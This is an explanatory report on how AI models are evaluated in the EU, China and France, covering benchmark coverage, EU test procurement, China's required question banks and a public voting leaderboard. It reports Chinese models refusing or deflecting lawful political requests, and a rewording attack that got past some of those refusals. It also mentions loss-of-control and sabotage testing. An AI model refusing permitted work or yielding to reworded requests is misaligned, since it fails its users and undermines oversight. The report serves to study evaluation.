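Specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation then recorded every capability and propensity tested by each question in a sample of 597. Three language models labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the specialists. Its kappa score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled all the questions.

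Three propensities dominated, and five of the code's 22 categories had no questions at all. A question could count towards more than one category:

| Category in the code of practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
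| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't show that a developer has assessed the risks properly. That seems right, but their numbers are less reliable than they appear.

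The figure for hallucination is inflated. Gemini classified most of MMLU's exam questions as tests of hallucination, on the grounds that a wrong answer presents a falsehood as fact. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. Their total of 115,700 MMLU questions also appears to include about 100,000 practice questions, since the test has only about 14,000.

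Some of the labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, the same number as tests of hallucination, and 1,855 as tests of reliability. The exam consists of very hard academic questions, many of them in mathematics, so it seems unlikely that three-quarters of them could reveal harmful tendencies. Gemini probably gave most of the exam the same set of labels. Good agreement across the whole sample could hide this problem, because only 30 of the 597 questions came from that exam.

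These errors make the benchmarks' coverage look better than it was, so correcting them would strengthen the main conclusion. The choice of benchmarks casts more doubt on the finding that some categories were empty. The researchers left out coding tests, although coding ability is relevant to both cyberattacks and automated AI research. They also left out a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, even though their own survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used it.

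A zero in the table therefore means that these six benchmarks do not cover a topic, though other tests may. METR had already published RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and Britain's institute had published RepliBench, which covers skills a model would need to copy itself. Prandi and colleagues acknowledged that developers also commissioned specialised tests, often confidential, but argued that these do not give the public any standard evidence.

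Newer tests have filled more of the gaps, including the British institute's work on sabotage, the US centre's tests of software exploits, and DualChem. But DualChem's questions are private, and so are many of the governments' tests. A regulator can now learn more about these risks than it could in 2025, while someone who relies on the benchmarks in product announcements has learned much less.

### What the AI Office buys

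The AI Office pays outside organisations to build many of the tests it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* notes.

The tender had six parts, or lots. Four matched the main systemic risks in the code of practice, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post by a procurement consultant, lists their budgets. The table sets these beside the totals that Prandi and colleagues got by adding up the categories relevant to each risk:

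| Risk | Questions in the six benchmarks | Budget for the lot |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | €2.0 million |
| Loss of human control | 844 | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | €1.2 million |

The AI Office put more money into each of the three neglected risks than into manipulation. Even the low question counts for those risks overstate how well benchmarks cover them. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 were about conflict with human values, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The high count for manipulation is no more reliable, because it includes every question labelled as a test of hallucination or bias.

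The remaining €2.28 million was for two other lots. One covers "sociotechnical" risks, such as damage to democratic processes, and the other pays for software, cloud computing support and methods for testing AI agents.

The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the official tender notice, describes what must be delivered on the five risks, though the tasks vary. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what threshold the risk becomes serious. They build new tests that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risk, carry out red teaming and user trials on request, and brief the office on new developments.

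A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, won the first lot, on weapons. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the term is three years, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the work on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis leads the work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). METR's contract with the AI Office covers loss of control.

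The tender is worth about €3 million a year over three years. Britain's institute gets at least £60 million a year, although that includes its staff costs and the tender excludes the AI Office's. The tender should still pay for a useful set of tests, but it is probably too small to fund many large trials with human participants, or new questions whenever the old ones become too easy for models.

The contractors come from a small field. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US centre (SecureBio, 2026), and Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice. Their experience is presumably one reason they won. But if SecureBio misjudges which biological tasks matter, the EU and the US could both make the same mistake. The Commission could also reduce concerns about conflicts of interest by publishing which contractors earn money from the developers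 whose models they assess.

The thresholds may be the most important thing the Commission is buying, because they define how much knowledge of, for example, viruses is too much. As with DualChem, where to set them depends partly on how much risk people will accept, so the question is not only for biologists.

### A proposal for independent standards

Paskov, Berglund and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND and the European think tank Interface wanted an independent body to set standards for evaluations. Their paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), starts with four criteria for a good test.

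The first is internal validity, which means that a result is true under the conditions of the test and is not due to chance or a quirk in the wording. The paper cites a finding that scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, varied noticeably across ten runs of the same test.

External validity, which includes construct validity, means that a test's result also holds outside the test. Meta checked whether its Llama 3 model would agree to harmful requests, but did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which is cheap to do. The result was therefore a poor guide to the danger once people could download the model.

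A test is reproducible if another team gets consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It is portable if different organisations can run it on their own systems without much extra engineering. The British institute's Inspect software helps with this.

Reproducibility and portability require testers to share their work, while the AI Office wants tests that only the Commission holds. Paskov and colleagues suggest releasing data and code securely to a trusted second team, which could then repeat a secret test. This would catch many mistakes without exposing the questions, though it would not reassure anyone who distrusts both teams.

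The taskforce would sit within one of two bodies that the AI Act already provides for, either the scientific panel (Article 68), whose members must be independent of AI developers, or the advisory forum (Article 67), which can include industry. Its members would come from universities, civil society, regulators and auditing organisations, along with government experts serving in a personal capacity.

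It would update its standards regularly, perhaps once a year, and decide which outside evaluators were qualified. It would also audit evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office. Checking the AI Office's tests may be its most valuable job, since a faulty test could lead the Commission to restrict a safe model or clear a dangerous one.

The taskforce would have little power of its own over developers. It would rely on them to promise documents and access to their models, including versions without safety filters, and to training data where necessary. Paskov and colleagues hoped to put these promises into the code of practice, which was still in preparation. The Commission would still decide on fines and market access.

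The proposed membership creates a conflict of interest, because people from auditing organisations would help decide which of their competitors were allowed to work. They could stay out of those decisions, but the field is so small that this might leave few people who understood the subject.

Paskov and colleagues also discuss how the plan could fail. Government salaries might not attract good researchers, and slow procedures could make the standards lag behind the technology. Extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators or stop existing ones from trying better methods. People might also become less careful because a model had passed an approved test, even if the test missed the real danger. Their alternatives include paying for shared testing equipment and rewarding people who find flaws, neither of which requires an agreed standard first.

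### Who can contest a test

For now, developers first decide what counts as an adequate test, and the AI Office can disagree. The phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise as methods improve. A fixed list of benchmarks would be clearer, but developers could train their models to do well on it, and it would soon be out of date.

Industry and civil society can both help draft codes of practice under Article 56 and serve on the advisory forum, but neither votes on which tests the AI Office uses. Developers have more influence in practice because they choose their own evaluations and write most of the documents the office reads.

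According to Gao, any person or organisation can report a suspected breach to the AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, and people who work with AI developers can report problems confidentially. But outsiders can complain only about what they can see. For example, a disability group might notice that a model gives its members bad advice about benefits but have no way to find out whether the developer tested for that.

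Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission, as Müller did. Parliament can also veto some changes to the rules. The Commission can use a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to change the computing threshold in Article 51, for example from 10^25 to 10^26, or to add benchmarks to the criteria. Parliament or the member states' governments can block the act within a set period. They cannot veto the tests and thresholds that the AI Office develops with its contractors, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

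A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical questions, judges usually give the Commission some discretion and check whether it followed procedure, got the facts right and gave proper reasons. They would be more likely to overturn a decision that ignored a developer's evidence than one based on a mediocre benchmark.

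People who think the Commission has been too lenient have much less chance in court. A private person or group usually has to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, which is hard when a model affects millions of people in the same way. If the AI Office never tests a model, they may have no decision to challenge.

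## China's required test questions for generative AI

Before companies in China offer a generative AI service to the public, they must test it on subjects that the state has listed, some of them political, with a minimum number of questions on each. They have less choice than developers in the EU, who choose most of their own tests.

The legal basis is a set of Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment before launch. Its provider must also file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had completed this registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank.

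Two documents describe the assessment. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released as TC260-003. Its successor is the State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard of the same title (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Both set the same minimum numbers of questions and the same pass marks.

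The standard is officially only a recommendation, and most of its numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference". But a company can't launch without the regulator's acceptance. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise based on a 2024 draft, reports that provincial offices of the regulator often want higher scores than the standard sets.

### The question banks

The state does not write the questions. It lists 31 risks in five categories, and each company writes its own questions about them:

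| Category | Examples | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | Invasion of privacy, defamation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
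| Failures in sensitive services | Wrong or useless medical or financial information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870. The company must update the bank at least once a month. The 2025 standard also requires the questions to cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text or images.

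The company also builds two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories. The other contains questions that it must not refuse, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health.

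### Where political values enter

The category on socialist core values includes content that most governments oppose, such as the promotion of terrorism. It also includes offences against the Chinese state, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability. The last two are vague enough to cover ordinary criticism. For example, a truthful answer about a food safety scandal could harm the national image. The list ends with any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so new laws can widen the test without a new standard.

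The discrimination category has the largest minimum number of questions. In Britain, by contrast, ministers announced that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. The Chinese test checks for discriminatory statements in a model's answers, but not for whether the model gives some groups worse help than others, which was the problem in the earlier example of welfare advice for disabled claimants.

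### One company's test from sample to result

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that handles only Chinese text, and its question banks are the minimum size. It draws random samples from them. People judge one set of answers for the 31 risks, and software that looks for keywords or classifies text checks another. The chatbot's results here are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks are the real minimums:

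| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Chatbot's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 941 acceptable (94.1%) | Pass |
| Answers checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 918 acceptable (91.8%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
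| Questions to answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% | 21 refused (7%) | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it must pass all four tests, and it refused six too many questions about subjects such as Chinese history. The company could train it to be less cautious, but it might then start to answer questions it should refuse, and it can answer only three more of those without failing that test.

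Under the 2024 document, the company would report that it had partly met the requirements, describe what it had tried, and explain how it planned to fix the problem. If it had done the assessment itself, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, would have to sign the report.

The 90% pass mark is an average, so categories with more questions have more effect on the result. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum 100 commercial questions, a model that failed only those 100 would still score about 95%, while one that failed only the 400 questions on socialist core values would score about 80% and fail.

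Companies may hire an outside assessor, but Bit Wise reports that almost none do. They give their question sets to the authorities, who also run their own tests before launch. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells help with compliance, recommends writing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aiming for the model to refuse at least 97% of those it should refuse.

Developers write the test questions themselves, so they can easily train their models on them, a problem known as contamination. The 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then retest the models, and it does not require those questions to differ from the ones in the assessment. Training on the test questions would make a research benchmark unreliable, but it makes more sense if the aim is to change how models behave. Even so, a model trained this way may still behave badly when users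 word their questions differently.

### Why the model must answer some questions

Without the bank of questions that chatbots must answer, a company could pass the test by making its chatbot refuse any question that mentioned China. That would be safe for the company but make a poor product, and the state presumably wants chatbots that can explain its political system and praise its martyrs.

The must-answer test counts only refusals, so an evasive or one-sided answer passes. An answer that criticises the political system could also pass, though a similar answer in the main test might count as a violation. Together, the tests favour models that give acceptable answers about politics over models that refuse to answer.

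The must-answer questions for a specialised service can leave out subjects it does not cover. The developer of a medical chatbot, for instance, can leave out history but should then add it to the subjects of the questions the chatbot refuses.

### Evidence from Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each in most cases. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five foreign ones refused less than 3%. Some answers were also false; for example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

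The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so general caution among Chinese models does not fully explain it. Pan and Xu tested three of the four Chinese models in 2023, before TC260-003 existed, so those three models' results may reflect the Interim Measures or older censorship rules, but not the question banks.

A later experiment changed only the setting of a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each came in three versions, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. These are the shares that four Chinese and four American models refused in English:

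| Setting | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The requests were otherwise the same, so the mention of China must have caused the difference. Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the cause was pro-government (53.7% versus 23.6%). Across all three settings, they refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government.

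A model that refuses this often could still pass the must-answer test, because the company picks the questions and can ask for the date of a dynasty instead of help with a petition.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, mentioning China had a much smaller effect. But the models deflected 23% of the requests, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Deflecting could avoid both a risky answer and a formal refusal, but the experiment can't show that developers trained models to deflect for that reason.

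*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to running the official test. The researchers asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. 2,100 of the questions came from a set by Fudan University and a state standards institute, both of which helped draft the official documents. The researchers wrote the other 203, which were about China's constitution. Three AI models judged the answers, after legal experts had corrected some of the models' judging mistakes.

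Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%. Chinese models had their biggest advantage on the constitution and socialist core values, and their smallest on commercial matters. Much of the test therefore seems to measure behaviour that American developers want too. But a refusal can count as compliance, so a cautious foreign model could do well on this test and still fail the must-answer test.

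Three legal experts in the study labelled 249 answers, and their agreement had a kappa score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. A company whose model scores close to 90% could therefore pass or fail depending on which expert marks the answers.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the test from other causes, such as training data. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. American developers don't have to put their models through the Chinese test, so state influence can reach a model without it. The standard also regulates training data by barring any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

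The most direct evidence that regulators change models is an official report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu. In the report, regulators credit companies including 360 with getting better at blocking politically sensitive content. This is the regulators' account of their own success, but it shows what they wanted.

### The official case and its critics

The introduction to the 2025 standard argues that generative AI is useful and widespread but has created many new cybersecurity risks, so a common safety baseline is urgent. This is reasonable for much of the list. A chatbot that reveals private information or gives bad medical advice could harm people in any country, and companies can prepare more easily when they know the minimum score.

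That argument is weaker for the political questions. The standard requires extra questions and keywords for political topics, from which Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line". Protecting a government from criticism is different from protecting users, even if the government regards criticism as a threat to stability.

The standard also omits some serious dangers. The 2024 document had a passage telling companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but no tests for these abilities. The 2025 standard dropped the passage. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building another benchmark, covering data leaks and false answers, among other problems.

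The question-bank tests do not require red teaming either. In a separate test with preliminary results, Liu and colleagues used software to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English. The models then complied with 74.5% of the reworded requests. A high refusal rate on plainly worded questions is therefore weak evidence of what a determined user can get.

Alibaba argued in 2024 that the state should control training data less and rely more on restricting what models produce. Its cloud business helped draft both documents, alongside universities, state institutes and other AI companies, and DeepSeek joined for the 2025 version. The companies' engineers know what is practical, but they also have an interest in a test their models can pass.

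### State control without a public say

The Chinese state has more control over this test than the EU has over most developers' evaluations. The state sets the subjects and pass marks, sees the questions and can stop a launch. Companies pay for the assessment and carry out most of it.

The public sees very little of this testing. Providers have to explain the limits of their services to users, but the standard does not require them to publish their questions or scores. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model. Many of the others may have been tested privately, and some came out before the rules existed. Publishing a score would not help anyone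 cheat, especially when the developer already has the questions.

The public has some ways to object to the rules. The standards committee invited comments on a draft in 2024, and every provider must accept complaints from the public and set a deadline for handling them. A user can complain to the company about a chatbot's answer, but the company did not choose the 31 risks and cannot remove one. Cui and colleagues note that legal scholars have called for more "transparent, efficient, and workable" AI regulation. One of them, Zhang Linghan, is listed among the drafters of both documents, so experts inside the process can criticise the rules in public.

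Full state control of a test makes it democratically accountable only if the public has some control over the state. Chinese voters cannot replace the national government in a competitive election, and no independent court can strike down its list of political risks.

The restrictions on chatbots may even make it harder to ask for a change. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi explained how to organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

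## France's compar:IA: a government ranking based on public votes

The French state runs compar:IA, a website where members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The service turns the votes into a ranking, which has no legal effect, unlike the Chinese regulator's list of answers a chatbot must not give. A French model topped the first ranking, ahead of models from Google and OpenAI, which led people to ask what the votes were measuring.

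### How the service works

The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, run and fund compar:IA, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). The project began as an attempt to collect French-language training data without infringing copyright. Such data is scarce; French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, for example. When the service opened in October 2024, it had free access to models from Google, Microsoft and three smaller companies, but it now pays for access.

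Users don't need an account. After agreeing to let the ministry reuse their data, they type any question and see two answers side by side. They can continue the conversation, react to individual messages, and vote for one model or declare a tie. The site names the models only after this choice.

compar:IA also shows estimates of the energy used for each answer, which a free software library called EcoLogits calculates from the model's size, its design and the length of the answer. These estimates are rough, and the site does not always report them consistently. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* describes one large Llama model as using ten times as much energy as the Chinese model GLM 4.5, but the figures in its table show about five times as much.

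The ministry publishes three sets of open data: conversations (about 410,000 entries), votes (about 149,000) and reactions (about 93,000), according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*. Before publication, software removes every conversation that seems to contain personal information, about 5% of the total. Anyone can study the data, but the terms forbid training models on answers from proprietary models and some open ones.

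It is hard to say how useful the data has been. By early 2026, 778 people had requested access through Hugging Face. The team surveyed them and got 25 replies, about a third of which mentioned training models. Twenty-five replies are far too few for an estimate of the return on public money like the one RTI made for TREC.

### From votes to a ranking

Counting wins would be a poor way to rank the models. A model that had won three votes out of three would come ahead of one that had won 900 out of 1,000, and beating a weak opponent would count as much as beating a strong one. compar:IA instead uses the Bradley-Terry method, which it set up with PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital platforms. Each model gets a single score, and its chance of winning depends only on its lead over its opponent:

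chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger model should win about 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of comparisons. The number 400 only sets the scale. CAISI used the same formula in its DeepSeek evaluation, with task difficulty in place of the opponent's score.

A program looks for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely. If model A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 64 out of 100, then A is 100 points above B and 200 above C. A should therefore beat C about 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This is useful because the 112 models in the June 2026 ranking make 6,216 possible pairs.

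The method assumes that one number can describe a model's appeal. If people prefer model A for recipes and model C for legal questions, the overall ranking will not show that. Uneven vote counts are another problem. In tests reported by the University of Michigan (2025), Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. In compar:IA's June ranking, the number of votes per model ranged from 65 to 7,937. The site publishes margins of error, which are wide enough that the model in second place could plausibly have belonged in ninth.

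A higher rank may also make very little difference to a user. In June, a large open model from the French company Mistral was third with 1,137 points, and a much smaller open model was 11th with 1,114. If compar:IA uses the usual scale, the Mistral model should win only 53% of votes between the two. By the site's estimates, the Mistral model uses about 49 times as much energy as the smaller one to produce the same amount of text.

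### A French model in first place

Mistral Medium 3.1 came first in the original ranking, published in November 2025. Two Google models followed, according to aivancity, a French AI school. An OpenAI model was seventh, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was outside the top ten. Technical tests had not suggested that Mistral was ahead. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* shows that the predecessor of Mistral's winning model ranked 25th of 115 on a broad index of capabilities when it came out in May 2025.

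aivancity complained that the votes rewarded fluent writing more than accuracy, and that models trained on a lot of French had an advantage. It concluded that the ranking could not be a reliable measurement and recommended its own rankings instead, so it was criticising a competitor.

The compar:IA team had already accepted the main criticism. Plushcap's *Classement compar:IA*, a summary of the team's post about the ranking, describes the ranking as a record of users' preferences that should complement factual and technical tests. The ranking page also has a notice saying that the ranking is not an official recommendation and does not measure whether answers are true. This is a fair reply, but many people will see headlines such as the Journal du Net's, which said Mistral had beaten Google and OpenAI, and never read the notice.

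DINUM had also agreed a partnership with the winner, Mistral, to test the company's proprietary models in government software until June 2026, according to the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). There is no sign that this affected the ranking, and outsiders can recalculate it because the votes are public.

### Why Mistral did so well

National pride is an unlikely explanation, because voters don't see the models' names until they have voted. They could sometimes guess, for instance by asking a model who made it. But Mistral's models ranked from second to 108th in June, which would be unlikely if voters were recognising and favouring them.

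Language may have helped Mistral, but it doesn't seem to explain the ranking as a whole. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared compar:IA with Arena, the commercial website on which it is modelled. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, compar:IA's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with Arena's overall ranking and 0.78 with its French-language one. If the French language were the main influence, the second figure should be clearly higher. However, the two figures cover slightly different sets of models, and they don't show how language affected Mistral's rank in particular.

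The evidence about style is much better. Zilinskas, who works on compar:IA, and his two co-authors from Université Paris Dauphine-PSL analysed 137,293 votes on French-language conversations. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula to include differences in formatting between the two answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 54%. The link was much stronger when people voted after a single question than after a longer conversation.

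compar:IA's website now adjusts for length and formatting by default, although users can turn this off. On July 27, 2026, the adjustment changed some models' places dramatically:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2 | 28 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

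Mistral's high position therefore depends heavily on how its answers look, but it may still be deserved. Bold text and headings can make an answer easier to use, and better models may organise their answers better. In either case, the adjustment would remove some real differences in quality along with the effect of appearance.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no proof that the adjusted ranking is better. Its correlation with Epoch AI's capability index was 0.70, against 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 3.1, the two models whose positions changed most. Settling the question would require showing voters the same answers with and without formatting.

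Until then, GPT-5.3 ranks first or 47th depending on a statistical choice made by a government team. The researchers sensibly recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

Who votes may also explain part of the result, but nobody can check, because compar:IA collects no information about voters' age, job or education. Termignon and colleagues think people already interested in AI are over-represented. Schools and universities use the site a lot, and science and education account for about a third of the prompts. Prompts about confidential work are probably rare, since users know the ministry may publish them.

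### Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

compar:IA started out with code from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

Picking the best of 27 scores can make a model look better than it is. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would remove this bias, but the developer would still have learned which version Arena's voters liked most.

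Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. They found that training on such data could more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions. This shows that the data helps a model produce answers that Arena's users prefer, but it may not make the model better at anything else. Singh worked for Cohere, whose models compete with those of Google and OpenAI.

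Arena replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. The second point is reasonable, but Arena could still have published how many versions each company had tested, so that readers knew how much selection had gone into a score.

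The French service has less reason than Arena to favour large developers, because it sells them nothing and publishes the same votes for everyone. compar:IA says it chooses models for their popularity, diversity and relevance to users, and makes a particular effort to include open ones. The ministry wants developers to use its data to improve their models, but a developer could also use it to learn that French voters like bold text. The ranking would then partly measure how closely each developer had studied the voters, though all developers would have the same opportunity to do so.

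### Whether the votes are democratic

compar:IA gives the public more influence than most benchmarks do, because users write the questions. A retired person asking about a pension and a pupil asking about photosynthesis both add to the test, without an expert deciding that either subject matters.

The compar:IA team, not the voters, chooses the models and the ranking method, and it decided to show energy use. Voters are self-selected and can't ask for accuracy to count for more than style, or for a separate test of advice to disabled people. Unlike an election, compar:IA has no register of voters, lets one person vote hundreds of times and doesn't lead to a binding decision, so its ranking is closer to a customer survey than to a democratic mandate.

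The service does better on democratic accountability. A ministry that answers to parliament runs it, the software is open, and anyone who disputes the ranking can download the votes and calculate another. Britain's AI Security Institute can't offer the same check on its secret tests. Openness is easier for compar:IA because disclosing everyday questions doesn't endanger anyone.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, involves people earlier, in deciding what a good answer is. Its website Weval lets anyone write test questions and set the criteria for judging the answers. In India, it works with the data organisation Karya and Microsoft Research on Samiksha, which builds tests around local languages and needs. In 2023, it worked with Anthropic to ask roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot.

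These projects let people question the test itself, which compar:IA's voters can't do. But Weval's contributors are self-selected, as compar:IA's voters are, and the organisers of the other two projects decide whom to invite. Developers can ignore the results of all three.

The French government could combine the two approaches fairly cheaply. The compar:IA team has already suggested separate rankings by subject, and a panel of citizens chosen by lot could decide which subjects should have one. The existing votes would show which answers people liked on those subjects. For subjects such as medicine, the ministry would also have to pay experts to check whether the popular answers were correct.

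## Proposals for new ways to pay for benchmarks and evaluators

compar:IA relies on volunteers to write questions and judge the answers. Volunteers can't test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so somebody has to pay specialists to do it. Three proposals would change who that is and who gives the specialists their instructions.

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would hire the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would collect fees from developers, accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a government office called TELOS (Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science), which would pay outsiders to build benchmarks for national scientific goals. Meanwhile, six American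 companies have agreed with the White House to hire their own auditors by the end of 2026.

A hypothetical audit makes the four arrangements easier to compare. A developer plans to release a model in three weeks. For $2 million, an evaluator tests whether the model would help people with no biology training make a dangerous virus, and finds that it would. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and wants the evaluator to drop the finding from the report.

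| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who could keep the finding quiet | What happens if the developer stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House agreement | The developer | The developer | The developer | It breaks a promise but no law |
| Pooled fund | The fund, with companies' money | The fund | The developer or the fund, unless later standards require publication | The fund loses money and access to the model |
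| Federal clearinghouse | Companies, through opt-in fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, if reports are confidential | The clearinghouse has no audit to assign |
| TELOS | The government, but only for building the test | Nobody, since TELOS picks only the test's builder | The developer, if it runs the test privately | The public leaderboard has no score for the model |

### Auditors hired by the companies they check

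President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company monitors its models through internal controls, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator then does its own check, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports.

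In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. A company can therefore hire an auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

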